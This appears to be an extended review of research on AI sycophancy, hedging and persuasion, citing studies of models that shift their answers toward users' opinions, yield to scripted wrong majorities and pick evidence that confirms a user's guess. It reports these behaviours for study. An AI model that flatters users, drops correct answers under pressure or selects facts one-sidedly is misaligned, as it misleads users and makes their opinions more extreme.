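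On climate change, the target was 10, for the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers within 0.2 points of each other. Grok averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing but 6.8 for strong sceptics, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics took their side outright. When Gemma took a position, it kept to the consensus, but it took one in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% of its answers to others.

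All six systems condemned Nazism even when pressed, including to users who had expressed sympathy for it. But when Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza, every system followed the user's taste, even Gemma, which never took a position on abortion. Claude averaged 8.2 for people who liked pineapple on pizza and 4.5 for people who didn't.

Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics reflects a policy rather than an inability. The pizza results support this, though a model might also take a question of taste to be about what the user would enjoy. That explanation cannot account for Grok's answers on climate change. On abortion, the users supplied opinions but no new facts, so Bayes' rule does not justify the eight-point difference in averages.

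### Language and wording

Users also reveal something about themselves through the language they write in. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for and against. Of the variation that depended systematically on language, topic or model, language accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. No language's neutral passages leaned the same way on every topic.

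But this systematic variation was just 12% of the total. The rest came from differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language, such as whether a prompt about climate change asked for a news article or mentioned a particular aspect. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a quirk of translation could look like an effect of language. The study shows that two people who ask for a neutral account of immigration in different languages may get different accounts, but it didn't test whether models move towards a user's opinion.

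A model's agreement can also depend on the language of the prompt. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three models from 2024 the same 353 opinions in six languages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 160 of them in Arabic, 63 in English and 37 in Portuguese. The prompts attributed the opinions to a friend of the user, so some of this agreement may not have been sycophancy toward the user. Current models may also behave differently.

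Small changes in the wording of an English question also affect how often models agree with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to confirm personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. They agreed 48% of the time when the user asked "Is Luna the better choice?" Agreement fell to 41% for "Luna is the better choice, right?" and rose to 68% for the same sentence ending in "maybe?" Parikh tested both options for each decision, so a model's preference for one option couldn't explain the difference.

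Newer models often agreed less when the user's wording included "right?" than when the question was neutral. For Claude Fable 5, the drop was 32 points. But when users wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both wordings reveal the same preference, so a model that was discounting the user's wishes should have treated them alike. The lower agreement with "right?" may therefore not be progress against sycophancy. Some of the agreement with "maybe?" could be reasonable, because the sentence might mean only that Luna could be the better choice.

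In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked models contested debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter. They added a remark suggesting yes or no, with certainty ranging from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". On average, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 said yes roughly four times as often when the remark suggested yes as when it suggested no. Across the study's three sets of questions, greater certainty generally produced more agreement, and remarks phrased as commands had the most consistent effect.

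On a public controversy, a user's greater certainty gives a model little reason to move further, because people on both sides feel certain and their certainty doesn't show who is right. The remarks also contained no reasons. Telling models not to be sycophantic reduced the problem in some and worsened it in others. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. With the most certain users, Claude Opus 4.6 had said yes about 25 times as often when the remark favored yes as when it favored no. With this method, it said yes about equally often in both cases.

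### Sustained argument and majorities

Timoneda cites research by Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. This fits the earlier finding that released models readily abandon correct answers when a user just asks whether they are sure.

A long argument may contain good reasons, so a changed answer isn't always a fault. To tell whether it is, a developer could script one user to argue for a claim and another to argue against it, using only arguments the model already knows. A model that had already weighed both sets of arguments should end with about the same confidence in the claim with either user. If it ends at 0.7 with one and 0.3 with the other, its confidence depends on which user it talked to.

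It can be rational for a model to defer to several people who disagree with it. Suppose a model is 95% sure of an answer, only two answers are possible, and three people say it is wrong. If each person judges independently and is right 80% of the time, their disagreement divides the model's odds of 19 to 1 by 64, and its confidence should fall to 23%. If all three copied one source that is right 80% of the time, the odds should fall only to 4.75 to 1, or 83% confidence.

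In *Silent Dissent* (October 2026), Ni and Zou examined the internal workings of models that had given in to a majority. Their questions depended on an unstated fact. For example, to name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer 8% of the time, compared with 25% for Gemma 4, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

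The researchers then used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is closest to producing. They measured how often the unstated link, such as Spain, appeared among the top 100 words, and subtracted how often an unrelated entity did. In models that had just adopted the wrong answer, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for Gemma, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for Llama. When they hid the model's earlier answer, the difference for Llama rose to 0.25, and the other three stayed clearly above zero.

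So the models still represented a premise of their first answer while giving a different answer. Ni and Zou caution that this doesn't show that the models believed the first answer. The models also represented the link behind the majority's answer, and they could have worked out the original link again from the question without relying on it. In an exploratory test, strengthening the original link sometimes restored the first answer in the two Qwen models but had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

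These results come only from four open models answering factual questions under pressure from other AI agents. Still, they are a reason not to treat a model's concession as proof that it has reconsidered. They are also a reason to give less weight to agreement among AI systems that can see each other's answers, because some may state the majority's view without having found a new reason for it.

### The opposite fault

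A model that ignored everything users said would have a Pander Score of zero, but it might also ignore good evidence, a limitation Botas and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.4 in the social media claim, and a user shows it a new trial whose results are three times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds should rise from 2:3 to 2:1, and the credence to 0.67. An assistant that stayed at 0.4 would make as serious a mistake as one that moved to 0.67 because the user sounded worried.

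The assistant also has to consider whether the trial exists. It can judge the evidence directly if it can read the paper. If it has only the user's summary, it should change its confidence less and could say that its estimate depends on the summary: "If the trial found what you describe, I'd put the chance at about two in three."

Some models lean against the user. This differs from rigidity because the user's opinion still affects the answer, so a sceptic and a believer would again hear different things about the same evidence. On Bhalla and Gligorić's debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes less than half as often when a very certain user suggested yes as when one suggested no. The method that worked well for other models made it lean slightly further against the user.

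A good test therefore needs two kinds of message. When a message gives an opinion with no new information, the model's confidence should hardly change. When it gives evidence of known strength, the model's confidence should change by about as much as the evidence warrants. Bhalla and Gligorić report that their method left models responsive to genuine evidence. The results from *BASIL* show why this check matters. If a model responds too weakly to evidence and its sycophancy compensates for this, removing only the sycophancy will make its answers worse.

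### Receptiveness without deference

An assistant can keep its view and still take the user's seriously. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, September 2026) distinguishes how a model engages with a user from whether it changes its judgment. Suppose a user likes a poem that the model would otherwise call bad. The model defers if it calls the poem excellent. It is receptive but independent if it says that it can see the poem's appeal but thinks the poem has important flaws. It is independent but dismissive if it tells the user that they are wrong to like the poem.

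Psychologists associate receptiveness with acknowledging the other person's view, pointing out areas of agreement, hedging and putting things positively. Some tests of sycophancy penalize similar features. Isley and colleagues found that in replies telling people on a Reddit forum they had behaved badly, receptiveness correlated at 0.64 with scores for "social sycophancy", meaning validation, positivity and indirectness. When they had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose substantially. Training a model to lower those scores might only make it ruder.

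In an experiment, 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the receptive versions of model-written replies only 0.13 points higher. They also expected the person asking for advice to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. Just telling a model to be receptive can make it more deferential, but the researchers largely avoided this by settling the model's independent judgment before having it write the reply.

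A model can keep the same verdict and still change how confident it sounds, though. "You were wrong" and "I think you may have been wrong" give the same verdict, but the second expresses more doubt. Because hedging is one of the signs of receptiveness, a model could soften its claims whenever a user disagrees and still pass a check on its verdicts. Researchers could detect this by applying the fair-bet test to the replies before and after rewriting.

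An assistant can avoid the problem by being open to the user's reasons while stating its own claim as firmly as before. Suppose it has concluded that eating factory-farmed meat is probably wrong, and a user replies that this is ridiculous because everyone eats meat. The assistant could answer: "Most people do, and sharing food with family matters. I still think it's probably wrong, because the animals suffer a great deal and most shoppers have other options. If you know that the farm you buy from treats its animals differently, that would change my answer."

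## How readers respond to confident and hedged answers

An assistant that tries to express 40% confidence succeeds only if its readers conclude that it is about 40% sure. Readers may instead skim past the hedge, trust an answer because it is long, or think an answer is fair because it agrees with them.

### What readers take from a hedge

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to academic or trivia questions and saw only the model's explanation, while the researchers also had the probability the model had computed internally.

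Readers of the models' usual explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations. On the academic questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

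The researchers then had the models begin by writing that they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers' confidence rose with each step. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence, although they didn't help readers spot mistakes. That could be a problem for contested questions, which tend to get long answers. Several careful paragraphs might leave a reader more confident than the opening hedge was meant to make them.

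When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the academic questions didn't improve, because they knew too little to correct the model.

An AI's hedges are more useful to readers who can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong half the time by design. People who saw these answers without hedges agreed with 81% of them and got 64% of the questions right. In another group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as for people who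 had no AI (74%). Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges helped by making people more careful in general. Hedges that appeared mostly on the AI's wrong answers might have helped more.

Some hedges reduce readers' reliance on an answer much more than others. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 88% of answers that began "I'm sure it's", 84% that began "It's most likely", and only 4% that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's". They relied on 68% of answers with "I'm fairly sure" but 52% with "I'm pretty sure", although most speakers would use the two phrases interchangeably. Reliance is a yes-or-no choice, though, so someone who accepts any answer that seems at least 70% likely will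 rely on both "most likely" and "sure" answers, even if they notice the difference in confidence.

These experiments show that readers notice large differences in expressed confidence, but not that they would notice the difference between 0.4 and 0.3, the illustrative answers to the social media question under conciliationism and the total evidence view. A developer could spend a long time choosing between those views, yet most users might not be able to tell the resulting assistants apart.

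### How agreement changes attitudes

For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the researchers told the model to affirm the person's opinion on gun control, told it to question that opinion, or gave it no instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

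*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.0 points higher, while a disagreeable one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so the result is better evidence of what a very agreeable assistant can do than of what an ordinary one does.

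In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. The agreeable chatbot led to more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one only when both gave facts. Validation alone made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that states no verdict on abortion could therefore still make someone's opinion more extreme by choosing facts that support it.

People also called the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. A developer who asks users whether their own conversations were fair may therefore reward sycophancy. Stray's standard partly avoids this problem because people on both sides judge the same answer.

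Iyer also summarizes experiments on personal conflicts, which had similar results. People who discussed a dispute with an agreeable AI became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that a warmer tone made no difference to this effect, and that the AI's endorsement of what people had done changed their behavior. This supports the idea that an assistant can be receptive to users as long as it keeps its judgment independent.

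### Why a rational user can be misled

People tend to favor evidence for what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that an AI can mislead even a user without this bias by choosing examples that support the user's belief. The user only has to assume that the examples are a fair sample.

Their experiment used a game in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers are even, and everyone first saw 2-4-6. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the AI offers 8-10-12 as another set that fits the rule. If the numbers run from 1 to 20 and can repeat, 1,000 sets fit the true rule but only eight fit the guess. A player who thinks the AI picked a valid set at random will reason that 8-10-12 had a 1 in 8 chance of appearing if the guess is right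 and a 1 in 1,000 chance if any even numbers will do. That raises the odds on the guess 125-fold. But if the AI picked the set to suit the guess, it would have shown 8-10-12 whether or not the guess was right, so the set is no evidence for the guess.

The AI has said nothing false, and the player has reasoned correctly from a mistaken assumption about how the AI chose what to say. A worried parent could make the same mistake if an assistant cited five real studies linking social media to anxiety and left out five that found no link.

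Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds with GPT-5.1. The table shows four of the five versions they tested, with confidence measured from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose number sets | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
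| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most players who saw random sets failed, but they became much less confident. Players whose AI had no special instructions also usually failed, but became slightly more confident. The random group had more dropouts, which may have affected the comparison. The game is also abstract and low-stakes, and people may hold their political opinions too firmly for a few examples to matter.

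A larger experiment found that sycophantic advice can still bring people with opposite leanings closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting stock prices and judging public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI raised 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

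When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, but it wasn't significantly wider than without AI. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

These results are consistent with Batista and Griffiths's if slanted advice can still be informative. In the number game, a player learns almost nothing new from a set chosen to confirm a guess, but an AI that gives an investor eight arguments for a plan and five against has probably mentioned something they hadn't considered. Users who know that assistants flatter people can also discount the praise. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did.

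Convergence isn't always an improvement, though. People who converge on a stock forecast may be learning from the same facts, but people who converge on whether it is wrong to eat meat may just be absorbing the model's opinion, which is the danger described in the argument from reach.

### Whether firmness or information persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the persuasion studies. Nearly 77,000 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models instructed to move them towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques from psychology, such as presenting an issue in different moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. After a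 month, more than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but it is very uncertain because there are only eight data points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so people seem to respond to the appearance of evidence even when the claims are false.

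Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments with voters in three countries. Their models relied more on relevant facts and evidence than on sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and ordinary users might be less wary.

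In March 2026, Chen, Kalla and Le published *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports two experiments about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, with 19,145 participants. They gave newer models the same instruction to provide information that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, but found that it had no overall advantage. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect slightly, from 17 to 20 percentage points, but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

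Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. They then compared the ratings with how far people's attitudes had moved on a five-point scale.

| Strategy | Change in attitude for each extra point on the rating |
|---|---|
| Urging the user to act, such as by signing a petition | +0.38 |
| Citing sources and numbers | +0.01 (not significant) |
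| Hedging and acknowledging trade-offs | −0.12 |
| Challenging the user's position | −0.33 |

Hedging was associated with less persuasion but may not have caused it, since a model might hedge more when the user is already resisting. The model's ratings of hedging also matched a human reviewer's less closely than most of its other ratings did. None of the ten strategies was assertiveness itself, because a model can challenge someone tentatively or agree with them very firmly.

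The evidence so far points more to information than to firm wording as what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied the instruction to give information, and Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes. Results from newer models weaken this conclusion but don't show that tone matters more. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people the same facts in firm and hedged wording.

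If information is what persuades readers, softening a verdict won't do much to limit an assistant's influence. An assistant could say that it only slightly favors legal abortion, then give 20 facts for one side and three for the other. An assistant that gives no verdict could choose its facts just as unevenly, so both policies need rules for choosing facts as well as for expressing confidence.

### What hedging costs

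Hedges make people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues compared how often people answered correctly when a given AI answer included a hedge and when it didn't.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

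A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it improves average accuracy only if the AI's answer has more than a 26% chance of being wrong (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4)). For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is 43%. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 100 people, but they show why an assistant shouldn't hedge every answer. If it is 95% sure that two drugs are safe together, saying "I'm not sure" will probably mislead more people than it protects.

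First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.9 on a five-point scale among people who saw these hedges and 3.3 among people who saw no hedges. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make assistants sound more confident than they are.

The benefits of firmness are clearest when a belief is false. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, an AI used specific facts to argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 out of 100 would typically have ended at about 64. The experiment didn't test a hedging AI, so it doesn't show how much of this effect a more cautious one would have lost. But an AI that only said people disagree about the moon landings would have given believers little reason to change their minds.

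This result supports following the evidence. It is also consistent with conciliationism, because informed people don't split evenly over such theories. It counts against reporting only what share of the public takes each side, and against extending reticence to questions of fact.

An assistant's ability to persuade users depends partly on how they see it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT had three rounds of conversation to talk people out of a misconception about economics and towards the view that academic economists share. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. An assistant that tells users abortion should be legal may therefore be less able to correct a factual error made by someone who disagrees. That is a practical reason to be reticent about values and firm about facts. Reticence can't fully protect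 an assistant's reputation, though, because users may also see its corrections as biased.

### Whether readers can tell reticence from doubt

If an assistant says it would rather not take a side on abortion, users might think it finds the arguments evenly balanced. They might also suspect that it has an opinion it isn't allowed to share, or assume that it privately agrees with them.

People explain ordinary hedges in several ways. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants in the two groups that saw hedged answers why the AI had expressed uncertainty. Of these, 102 thought the AI couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting sources, and 10 thought the question was inherently difficult. A few gave reasons unrelated to doubt, such as avoiding liability or obeying a rule against giving medical advice.

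The wording affected these explanations. People were more likely to blame the question or the available information after reading "It's not clear" than after "I'm not sure" (52% against 41%), and less likely to blame the AI itself (7% against 21%). "I'm not sure" may therefore lead some users to think a better assistant would know the answer, which is another reason to prefer specific hedges.

Kim's participants saw hedged answers but no refusals to judge, so their explanations don't show whether readers can tell hedging from refusing to judge. The persuasion experiments don't show this either, because their AIs argued for a side. The neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to refusing to judge, because it presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Researchers could ask people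 who had talked to it what they thought its opinion was.

A direct test could give three groups the same summary of the arguments about abortion with different endings. For the first group, the assistant would add that it prefers not to give its own view. For the second, it would add that it finds the arguments evenly balanced, and for the third it would add nothing. Readers would then use the fair-bet test to estimate the assistant's confidence that abortion should be legal. If the first two groups both answered 0.5, readers would be taking reticence as a sign of doubt. If the first group's answers followed their own opinions, they would be assuming that the assistant agreed with them.

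A fourth version could test the reporter by ending with a poll in which 60% of people favor legal abortion. Readers who then put the assistant's confidence at 0.6 would be mistaking the share of people who hold a view for the assistant's confidence in it. Researchers should also measure readers' own opinions before and after, because the poll could sway even readers who understand that the assistant hasn't taken a side.
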